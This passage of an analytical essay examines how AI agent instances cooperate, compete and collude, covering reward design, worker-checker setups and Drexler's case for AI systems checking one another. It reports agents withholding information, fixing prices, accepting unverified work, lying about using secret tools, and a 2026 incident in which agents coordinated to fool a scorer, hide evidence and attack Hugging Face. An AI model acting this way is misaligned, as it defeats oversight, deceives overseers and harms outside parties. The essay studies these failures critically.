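| **Only the main agent learns** | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| **All agents share the team's credit** | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| **The judge filters each subagent's credit** | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% |

Training the subagents with shared credit made their reports worse. A misleading report gets rewarded if the main agent finds the right answer anyway, and a good report gets penalised if the main agent ignores it.

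In the filtered version, the team attempts each question four times, and the training process compares each attempt with the average. If an attempt is above average, every subagent gets positive credit except those whose reports were harmful. If it is below average, every subagent gets negative credit except those whose reports were helpful.

Accuracy improved by only one percentage point over the starting model, and Wu and colleagues give no margins of error. The same judge labelled the reports during training and for the comparison, so some of the increase in helpful reports may reflect that judge's particular standards. But the method shows how to make credit more precise without setting subagents against each other. A helpful report earns positive credit only when the whole team does well, so a subagent gains nothing from a teammate's failure.

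### When credit brings back rivalry

Other ways of rewarding contributions can recreate the conflict that a team reward removes. Suppose A and B would each contribute 3 units to a project. A then writes a note that would let B contribute 2 more, and A can share it without reducing its own contribution.

| What A's reward measures | A keeps the note | A shares the note |
|---|---|---|
| **The team's total** | 6 | 8 |
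| **The difference A makes** | 6 − 3 = 3 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| **A's own contribution** | 3 | 3 |
| **A's share of the total** | 50% | 37.5% |

If A is rewarded for its own contribution, it has no reason to pass on the note. Rewarding A for its share of the total gives it a reason to hide the note. "Maximise your share" is an agent-relative objective, and one instance's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

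Anderson warns that rewarding agents for their apparent contribution could lead them to free-ride, claim credit for others' work, or disguise their own work so that nobody can take it. In automated research, for example, agents that can see one another's code might make theirs harder to follow. Anderson predicts this behaviour but gives no observed case. Adding another model to catch it might not solve the problem, because agents that were still rewarded more for cheating could learn to cheat less visibly.

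The difference reward can also create rivalry if one agent can affect what the others do. Suppose a team needs a single result worth 1, and A and B both find it. Removing either agent would not change the team's score, so each has a difference reward of 0. If A can stop B from finding the result, A's reward rises to 1 even though the team is no better off. Calculating A's reward by rerunning the task without A, from a point before A interfered, would remove this incentive because B would then find the result.

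### Ten copies with nothing to lose by sharing

An instance that cares only about its own contribution is indifferent to sharing a note when sharing doesn't reduce that contribution, so an instruction to help the group should be enough to make it share. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this with eight models in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Each run used ten instances of one model for 20 rounds. The prompt gave every instance the goal of "maximizing the system's overall revenue" and an instruction to cooperate with the others.

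The instances started with different pieces of information, 100 in all. Each instance always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces. A public directory listed which instances held which pieces. Instances could send as many requests and answers as they liked, and they kept a copy of anything they shared. Completing a task earned $10,000 for the instance that submitted it. Sharing information did not change the sender's revenue.

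The best policy was therefore to ask for every missing piece, answer every request truthfully, and submit each task when it was ready. A task usually takes two rounds, one to ask for the pieces and another to submit the result, so ten instances with two tasks each at a time can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, because sharing gradually gave the instances more of the pieces they would need later.

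Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 161 tasks over five runs, o3-mini 103 and o3 only 34, even though o3 is generally more capable than o3-mini. Across all eight models, Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between general capability and performance on this task, although eight models are too few to rule one out. With 20 instances, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73% of the new maximum and o3 18%, about the same as with ten.

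#### Unwilling or unable?

To find out why the models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the necessary requests, and the instances had to answer them. In the other, the instances had to make the requests, and the system answered truthfully. A model that does badly only in the first version seems to be withholding information, while one that does badly only in the second seems unable to ask for what it needs or submit its work.

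The researchers also tried two changes to the original experiment. One added the three-step policy to the prompt, and the other paid instances a $1,000 bonus for each piece they shared. All results in the table are percentages of the 204-task ceiling.

| Model | Original | Automatic requests | Automatic answers | Policy in prompt | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
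| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| **o3-mini** | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| **o3** | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

With automatic answers, o3 reached 95%, so it could clearly ask for information and submit tasks. It reached only 15% with automatic requests, so its main problem seems to have been how it handled requests from its copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but asked poorly.

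The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Its instances completed half the tasks when they made their own requests, but only 17% when the system made the requests for them. If unwillingness to share were the only problem, automatic requests shouldn't have lowered the completion rate. The instances still answered 77% of requests, but they submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had every piece, down from 95%. The large number of automatic messages may have distracted them. So a low score with automatic requests doesn't always mean that a model is unwilling to share.

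The sharing bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, and raised o3-mini's from 103 to 123. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output hardly changed. The bonus was 10% of a task's value for each piece sent, so the senders of four pieces could earn $4,000 between them on a $10,000 task. Even so, o3 answered only 69% of requests, whereas an instance that cared only about its own revenue would have answered all of them.

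#### Competition or confusion

One possible explanation is that the models fell into competitive habits. The prompt included a board showing how much each instance had earned, which may have made the task look like a contest. The instances also recorded "private thoughts" in each round, and 39% of o3's contained phrases about withholding information or gaining leverage. One called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote nothing of this kind.

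When the researchers removed the revenue board from view, along with public system messages and the instances' record of their earlier thoughts, GPT-5-mini's output rose by 49% and o3's by 22%. These increases fit this explanation, but any of the three changes could have caused them. Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, perhaps because it had used some of the missing information to coordinate.

Training can make models more competitive. Anderson reports that Claude models lied to other agents and threatened rivals in a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Yadav and colleagues used o3 through its public interface, so they couldn't check whether its training had a similar effect.

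Misunderstanding probably explains much of the remaining shortfall. Stating the three-step policy raised DeepSeek-R1 from 46% of the ceiling to 82%, and GPT-5-mini from 39% to 77%. Both did better with the policy than with the bonus, which suggests they were willing to help but hadn't worked out what the group's goal required. In the original experiment, o3 also failed to submit more than half of the tasks it could have completed. This earned nothing for o3 or the group, so neither selfishness nor rivalry easily explains it.

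Yadav and colleagues conclude from the private thoughts that the failures to share were often deliberate. This is plausible for o3, because its remarks about bargaining match what it did. But o3-mini had similar difficulties with automatic requests, and only 0.1% of its thoughts contained such remarks. The sample reply in the prompt also put the thoughts after the actions, so a model may have written some of them to explain choices it had already made. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the thoughts may rationalise choices rather than cause them.

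#### Newer models

All eight models date from 2025, and later evidence is less direct. Most of the models that Anthropic tested in 2026 did badly on hidden-profile tasks, but competition is a less likely reason because each group made one joint decision and had no separate revenues to compare. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem show that newer instances can pursue a common goal through a long project. Neither result shows whether an instance withholds free information when its own revenue is displayed.

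### Telling models that they face themselves

A developer might hope that instances would cooperate more if they knew the others were copies. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 in a repeated public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally.

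Some prompts told the model to prioritise collective welfare, others told it to maximise its own payoff, and neutral prompts gave only the rules. The prompt called the other player "another AI agent" in half the games and used the model's own name for that player in the other half.

The other players' names should make no difference to a player that values the total. Each point it contributes adds 0.6 to the total, regardless of who the others are or what they do, so it should always contribute all 10. A name can matter to a selfish player that expects a copy to make the same choice it does, because in a two-player game each gets 16 points a round if both contribute everything and 10 if both contribute nothing.

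Only Long and Teplica's third study used real copies. The first two paired GPT-4o with Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 with Qwen3, so any claim in them that a model was playing itself was false. The table shows how naming the model changed its contributions when all the players had the same kind of prompt.

| Study | Players | With "collective" prompts | With "selfish" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Two different models | All four models gave less, by 0.4 to 2.8 points | All four gave more, by 2.0 to 3.3 points |
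| **2** | Two different models | Small changes, from −0.5 to +0.4 | Small changes, from −0.6 to +0.5 |
| **3** | Four copies of one model | Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 gave more, as did Qwen3 in early rounds; no clear change for GPT-4o | Qwen3 gave more and Llama 4 less; no clear change for the others |

The first study suggests that playing against a supposed copy makes selfish players more generous and group-minded players less so. Decision correlation could explain the increase among selfish players, but the decrease among players with collective prompts is harder to explain. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of defection, and some of the models noted that the other player could reason as well as they could. But a player that valued the total would have contributed even if the other player defected. The gap was already two or three points in the first round for every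 model except Llama 4, so it can't have been only a reaction to the other player's behavior.

Misunderstanding may have played a part here too. The first study repeated the rules and the other player's name in every round, and Sonnet 4 sometimes treated the repetition as significant. In one game it complained of "the SEVENTH reminder" and interpreted the messages as putting more and more emphasis on competition. Such remarks were rare, but they led the researchers to reword the prompts, stop repeating the rules and stop asking for reasons in the second study.

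In Long and Teplica's first study, when both players had selfish prompts, naming the model raised average contributions by at least two points in every case. In the second, two models gave slightly more and two slightly less. Long and Teplica see the second study as broadly confirming the first, with a slightly smaller effect, but these averages suggest a bigger change. The first study's results may therefore have depended largely on its wording and reminders.

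In the third study, four real copies played together, and naming the model mostly increased contributions under the collective prompt, though only seven of the study's 12 comparisons were statistically significant. This is encouraging, but the difference from the first study may not be due to the copies being real. The larger group also reduced what a player got back for each point contributed, from 0.8 to 0.4, and players knew less about who had contributed what.

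The models' written reasons don't settle the question. Long and Teplica collected them only in the first study, where models seldom discussed what it meant to play against themselves. The researchers had another model rate how cooperative the reasons sounded, and the average ratings mostly rose and fell with contributions. But a model could write cooperative reasons for a large contribution whatever had led it to contribute.

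A developer can learn more by changing details that don't affect the group's result, such as the other players' names or whether a revenue board is visible. If an instance shares less when the board is visible, something other than the group's result is influencing its choices.

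## When cooperation among instances is collusion

In the story that gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, the two robbers do best as a pair by staying silent, while the prosecutor wants them to confess. The prosecutor makes each a separate offer because their conflict of interest benefits everyone else. A shared utility would remove that conflict and help the guilty robbers avoid most of their punishment.

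The same thing can happen in ordinary business. Suppose two shops, A and B, buy a product for 10 and can sell it for 13 or 15. A hundred customers each buy one from the cheaper shop, or split equally between the shops if the prices are the same. The table shows each shop's profit, with A's first.

| | B charges 15 | B charges 13 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 15** | 250, 250 | 0, 300 |
| **A charges 13** | 300, 0 | 150, 150 |

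This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging 15 counts as cooperating. If both shops cooperate, they earn 200 more in total than if both defect, and their customers pay exactly 200 more. Each shop's incentive to defect therefore protects the customers from the higher price.

Two instances that ran the shops and valued total profit would have no reason to undercut each other. But if their shared utility also included what the customers paid, the two amounts of 200 would cancel out, and the instances would gain nothing by charging more. Whether cooperation is good depends on whom it affects and whether the shared utility includes them.

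### A definition based on who gains and who loses

"Collusion" usually means secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense, although Hammond and colleagues note that the term has no universal definition. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more exact definition, which compares two ways the same players could behave. It requires at least two colluders and at least one victim, and nobody can be both.

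- **Weak collusion:** every colluder gets a higher payoff from the new behaviour than from the old, and every victim gets a lower one.
- **Strong collusion:** in addition, both the old behaviour and the new behaviour are Nash equilibria.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this definition requires neither secrecy nor intent. Collusion harms its victims whether or not the colluders hide it, and Foxabbott and colleagues didn't want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

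If both shops raise their price from 13 to 15, they collude in the weak sense, and their customers are the victims. Whether they also collude in the strong sense depends on what they value. In a single round, two self-interested shops do not, because each could gain 50 by undercutting the other. If they meet repeatedly, both prices can be equilibria, because each shop can threaten to charge 13 forever if the other undercuts it.

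*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly lists internal monitoring and credible punishment as requirements for stable collusion among self-interested agents. Shops that both value total profit need neither, because charging 15 is already an equilibrium for them in a single round and neither is tempted to betray the other. Charging 13 is also an equilibrium, because a shop that raised its price alone would leave total profit at 300. Their move to 15 is therefore strong collusion.

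But strong collusion isn't necessarily worse for the victims than weak collusion. Suppose the robbers have the payoffs in Game 1 and both value the total of their payoffs. Confessing is no longer an equilibrium, so their silence is only weak collusion, even though the prosecutor is less likely to get a confession than before. For instances with a shared utility, weak collusion is the more useful test.

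### Teamwork, silent pricing and divisions of one firm

Two instances that openly divide up the work on a program aren't colluding if nobody loses by it. But suppose their program is so good that customers leave a rival company. Both instances may then be better off, and the rival worse off, than if the instances had worked together badly. That meets the weak definition of collusion, but few people would call it collusion, because the rival had no right to keep those customers. The definition therefore needs a judgement about which losses count.

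Rose and colleagues leave that judgement to an outside party, such as the operator of the platform. They object that language models may not have coherent utilities, and that an agent can collude at one moment and be a victim at another. They also want a definition that covers harm to outsiders, such as a company whose systems the agents break into, as happened in 2026. In their definition, a group colludes if its members communicate and then take actions that the outside party considers harmful. This definition is easier to apply to AI agents, but it works badly if the operator profits from the harm, as the owner of the two shops would.

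#### Matching prices without talking

The shops could also reach 15 without exchanging messages, by watching each other's prices. Customers would lose just as much, so this is still collusion in Foxabbott and colleagues' sense. It can also meet Rose and colleagues' definition, because they count observing another agent's past actions as communication. US antitrust law is narrower because it generally requires an agreement, and parallel prices alone don't prove one. Hammond and colleagues warn that this distinction may break down for AI agents, which can communicate in ways very different from ours.

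Anthropic tested both kinds of collusion in a pricing game with three to eight agents. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit, so they had no shared utility. With a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

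Collusion should be judged by how far prices stay above cost, because identical prices alone don't prove it. Sellers with the same costs would also end up with the same price if they competed hard. The explicit agreements are clearer evidence, and they aren't unique to this game. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its rivals in a simulated vending business.

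#### One owner or several

Now suppose that one company owns both shops. The US Supreme Court decided a related case, *Copperweld v. Independence Tube*, in 1984. A jury had found that Copperweld and its subsidiary Regal Tube conspired against a competitor set up by a former Regal manager. The Court overturned the verdict, holding that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements. It reasoned that the two have a complete unity of interest, and so treated them as what game theory would call a single player.

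Customers still pay 200 more when both shops charge 15, even if the shops have the same interests. Other parts of the law deal with this, including merger control and rules against monopolisation. So instances with a shared utility could fall outside the law on conspiracy and still collude in Foxabbott and colleagues' sense.

It also matters whose interests are united. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the Supreme Court held that American football teams were still capable of conspiring when they licensed their trademarks through a jointly owned company, because each team had its own business interests. By the same reasoning, two competing shops probably wouldn't become one firm by using instances of the same model, because the shops would still have different owners.

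### A worker and a checker

Developers often have one instance check another's work, and this is where a shared utility can most directly harm the people the instances work for. Suppose a worker and a checker each get 1 if the checker accepts the work and 0 if it rejects it. The principal loses 5 if the checker accepts bad work, and loses 1 if it rejects good work, because somebody then has to redo it.

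| Work and verdict | Worker | Checker paid for acceptance | Checker paid for accuracy | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good, accepted** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Good, rejected** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Bad, accepted** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| **Bad, rejected** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A checker rewarded when work is accepted does best by accepting everything. If a fifth of the work is bad, the principal loses an average of 1 per task, the same as with no checker. The worker also has no reason to be careful. The check fails because the worker's and checker's interests are fully aligned. They don't have to make a deal or hide anything, because each can see that accepting is best for both.

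A checker rewarded for accuracy wants good work accepted, as the worker does, but wants bad work rejected. The principal needs them to disagree about bad work, since the check is useful only if the checker will reject something the worker wants accepted.

A reward of 1 for every correct verdict is still a little crude, because it treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections alike. If *q* is the chance that the work is bad, the checker will accept the work when *q* is below 1/2. But the principal loses 5*q* on average from accepting and 1 − *q* from rejecting, so the checker should reject whenever *q* is above 1/6. At *q* = 0.3, the checker accepts and the principal loses 1.5 on average, compared with 0.7 if the checker had rejected. The developer can fix this by making the penalty for a wrong acceptance five times the penalty for a wrong rejection.

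The checker also needs enough at stake to resist a deal. Suppose two instances take turns as worker and checker, and the checker earns only 0.5 for accuracy. If they agree to accept each other's bad work, each gains 1 as the worker and loses 0.5 as the checker, for a net gain of 0.5. If accuracy earns 1, the gain and the loss cancel out. In general, the checker should lose at least as much from a wrong acceptance as the worker gains from it.

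Another solution is to include the principal's payoff in the shared utility. Accepting bad work would then be worth 1 + 1 − 5 = −3 and rejecting it 0, so even the worker would want the checker to reject it. This solution is better if the instances have that utility, but training and instructions may not give it to them. Rewarding accuracy works even if the worker doesn't care about the principal.

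But someone has to find out which verdicts were right. If the principal kept paying for acceptance and inspected one task in ten, it would have to fine the checker more than 10 for each bad acceptance it found, because the checker would gain 1 from every bad acceptance but be fined for only a tenth of them. Payment also doesn't help with flaws the checker can't see, and a copy of the worker is more likely than a different model to have the same blind spots.

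### Breaking a rule together

Paying for accuracy can cause a different problem if it conflicts with a rule. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied this in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*, and Cahyono (2026) describes and extends their experiment in *Sticky Collusion*. Two agents repeatedly check each other's work. The rule lets an agent accept the other's work only based on the complete record of how the other did it, but that record never fits into the messages they can send, so the rule only allows them to reject. In Cahyono's version, the records run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, and the agents have two rounds of messages with a limit of 200 characters.

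But the agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches the real quality of the work, which is usually good, so accepting usually earns the points. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept. Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Sometimes the agents agreed on it in their messages, and sometimes it began when one of them privately relaxed the rule.

The agents didn't have a shared utility, since points depended on individual verdicts and were not pooled. An agent could also gain by breaking the rule on its own. The result may therefore be weaker evidence of loyalty between agents than of how readily two agents learn the same shortcut. It also isn't obvious that anyone was harmed, because most of the work the agents accepted was sound. Cahyono considers it reasonable to adapt to a rule that nobody can follow, and is more worried about what happened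 afterwards.

#### What ended it

Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs, 15 for each of three models, once both agents had accepted each other's work for the second time. Each pair then resumed from its saved history under different conditions. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
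|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward continues** | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| **Reward stops, and the agents know** | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| **Reward continues, with a 10-point penalty for each unverified acceptance** | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| **Same penalty, with a message naming the violation** | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| **Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude in any of ten episodes. So the reward was needed to start the collusion, but the agents' memory was enough to keep it going. Deleting part of the memory, such as the agents' private reflections, usually didn't end it.

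Habit alone doesn't explain this. Cahyono also took pairs of agents from before their collusion began, when they had mostly rejected each other's work, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. The agents accepted the work in 88 of their 90 first verdicts. They could immediately drop a habit of rejecting work, but they kept the belief that a summary was good enough.

Replacing one of the agents had mixed results. Without a reward, the new agent never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models in the table. When the reward continued, collusion often returned. For Gemini, it returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, while two new agents began colluding within five episodes in 4 of 15.

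Removing the conflict between the rule and the reward was the most reliable remedy that left the agents' memory intact. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that the agents could send complete records, and then planted faulty work. The former colluders accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, so they were still checking quality, unlike the checker that earns 1 for accepting anything.

These percentages probably overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten rewarded episodes. All the main results also come from one kind of task, checking code.

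Training may prevent much of this behaviour. *PROVE* (2026) describes agents trained to rely on verified evidence in a game with the same kind of rule. After training, only one evaluation episode was collusive. One agent had rejected its partner's work seven times and had been told six times that its verdict was wrong. It then decided to accept, "prioritizing reward maximization". In the next episode both agents rejected again.

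### Collusion and concealment

Collusion and concealment can occur separately, since agents can collude openly or hide something innocent. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) measured each separately in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. In four-player games, they offered agents either a private message channel to use with a partner or a tool that gave both partners hints about strategy. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool took effect only if its chosen partner also agreed.

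Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. But when a neutral description replaced the words about unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Their refusals depended on being told that the tool was unfair, and someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to tell them.

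The instruction to win explains part of the result for some models. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time, down from 100%, though it still always accepted the channel. Wording that raised ethical concerns about the tool reduced acceptance to 16% or less among most of the larger models.

Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small models play with the tools. In the card game Liar's Bar, a player puts cards face down and makes a claim about them, which the next player can challenge. After two players got a private channel, the rate at which they challenged claims fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. The players competed for individual scores, so any common interest between the two partners came from their alliance.

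#### Who admitted it

Four newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) accepted every neutral offer of the channel when the prompt didn't mention an observer. The researchers later asked agents that had accepted a tool whether they had done so. In 72 of the 456 answers about secret tools, the agents falsely denied it, and in 65 of those 72 cases they had also chosen to keep the tool.

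Almost all the denials came when the observer had only the agent's own report and couldn't check it against the record. In that condition, Sonnet 5 always denied having accepted a secret tool. Opus 5 had accepted the same tools and never denied it, so it was willing to collude but not to lie about it. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting a fair version of the channel that every player could use, even though accepting that version wasn't collusion.

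There were only a few trials with fair tools, and a model might have treated its public report as another move in a game about bluffing. Even so, whether an agent's report is honest doesn't show whether the agent is colluding. An agent's silence about coordination doesn't rule out collusion either. In one of the settings Rose and colleagues studied, where collusion arose without instructions, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

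The agents in the pricing, checking and secret-tool experiments all colluded without a shared utility. *Colosseum* (2026) comes closer to a team with one goal. It tests whether agents that are supposed to pursue a joint objective form coalitions, in tasks such as dividing up software jobs or arranging transfers of hospital patients. According to Cahyono's summary, coalitions used a private channel to gain at the team's expense. Some agents also planned in their messages to collude but didn't act on the plan, so a developer who read only the messages would have overestimated the harm. These coalitions harm the team itself, so a shared utility that every member acted on would prevent them, but it would not protect a customer or a principal outside the team.

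### Can developers prevent AI systems from colluding?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that some AI systems can be used to check others, even if the systems are far more intelligent than people and nobody trusts any of them individually. This influential argument was a reply to people who thought such checks were hopeless because the systems would cooperate against us. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay that reprints the argument, lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

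| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Collusion succeeds even if some defect | A single defector can ruin it |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives |
| Free communication | Limited communication |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can't easily see |
| Everyone knows these circumstances | The systems don't know them |

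Drexler points out that developers often have practical reasons to choose the conditions on the right. Several different systems can propose competing answers to a question while others look for faults in them, and collusion fails if even one critic exposes a deceptive answer. A fixed model can also handle each question with no memory of the last one.

A team of instances with a shared utility meets most of the conditions on the left, and adding more checkers helps only if they might decide differently. Suppose 20 checkers each have a 10% chance of reporting a piece of bad work, and one report is enough. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is still 90%.

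Critics have raised the problem that copies may cooperate even without a shared utility, because they expect each other to choose alike. One answer is to treat all copies of a model as a single source of information and use different models to check their work. Instances could then not check their own copies on anything important, which may be inconvenient but isn't impossible.

A more fundamental objection is that if 20 systems much smarter than us would all do better by cooperating, we shouldn't expect to find a way to stop them. Giving them different goals might not be enough, because they could still all have reason to prevent people from switching them off. Two systems would have nothing to gain from a deal only if their goals were exactly opposed, and developers can't yet set a model's goals that precisely.

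This objection is strong against a contest between two very capable systems that can communicate freely, but weaker against Drexler's whole proposal, which doesn't depend on opposed goals alone. A system that wants to cooperate may be unable to if it can't communicate with the others and doesn't know what they have done. Drexler also needs to show only that some arrangement of systems would work, so one that fails doesn't refute the argument. But developers have to choose an actual arrangement, and limits on communication are hard to enforce among models that work over the internet.

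Recent experiments support some of Drexler's conditions more than others. Cahyono cites work by Keppo and colleagues in which adding sellers to a market generally reduced collusion, though not every time. Using different models was less effective in Cahyono's own experiment. When a new agent running a different model replaced one of the colluders and the reward continued, collusion re-formed within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. The two models had different weights, but the reward still favoured the same behaviour from both.

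The evidence most clearly supports making decisions without memory of earlier ones, since collusion stopped in every pair whose memory Cahyono wiped when the reward ended. A checker can often do its job without that memory, because it needs only the work and the standard the work has to meet. Going without memory is much harder for the instances doing the work, because in a long project they need to remember what they and the others have done.

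## Unauthorised coordination among AI agents in 2026

In most laboratory tests of collusion, researchers gave the agents a partner or a channel to talk through. In three cases that came to light in August and September 2026, agents that were meant to work alone contacted each other on their own initiative. They shared answers and tools, and hundreds of them joined an attack on a real company. Some also ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of success.

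This is weaker evidence than it seems that copies of a model already care about a common goal. Most of what the agents gave one another required almost no sacrifice, and many of the agents that took bigger risks thought they had already failed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task specifies a flaw in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

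These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

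The board began when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Such tasks were common, because the specified flaw often gave no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and thought a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript showed that it had already seen its flag by cheating. Most of their later projects were attempts to fool this scorer or hide the evidence from it.

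OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
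| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

The two investigations differ on the agents' main motive. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. They classified about 60 of the 100 agents as mainly having this motive and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records, though they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. The motive affects how much the agents' interests overlapped, because a solution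 to one task helps only the agents with that task, whereas a way to fool the scorer would have helped nearly every agent on the board.

The outside investigation was limited, so there is reason to treat the details cautiously. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation didn't cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's research systems, which continued until 19 July. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the internal model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though instances of that model had taken part. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and may have made the agents seem better coordinated or better intentioned than they were.

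### Message boards on public wikis

In September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis to collaborate on a test of web research.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents trading answers to a timed test on an abandoned German wiki. It identifies the agents only as "believed to be OpenAI's". Volunteers soon found more sites, so the extent of the coordination was still unclear.

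### Instances of Mythos 5

The third case involved a different company's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on cybersecurity tests of the model. According to Anderson, the instances used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. An instance also pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

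Anderson considers this coordination less serious than the OpenAI case, but doesn't say how many instances were involved or how much they helped one another. This example shows that unauthorised coordination isn't limited to OpenAI's models, but it can't show whether the instances had a common goal or were just using whatever they found.

### Were the agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Suppose two agents each have an answer that the other needs. Receiving an answer is worth 2, and sending one costs nothing. Each gets 2 if both share and 0 if neither does. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. T and R are therefore both 2, and P and S are both 0. This isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent gets the same payoff whether it shares or not, so a selfish agent has no reason to prefer either choice.

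Writing a message takes some time, which matters more in a timed test. If sending an answer lowers the sender's payoff by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 2, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, but an agent will still share if it gives the recipient's payoff a weight above 0.05. If 100 agents can use the same answer, a weight above 0.0005 for each of them is enough. Sharing on a message board is therefore very weak evidence that instances would make sacrifices for each other.

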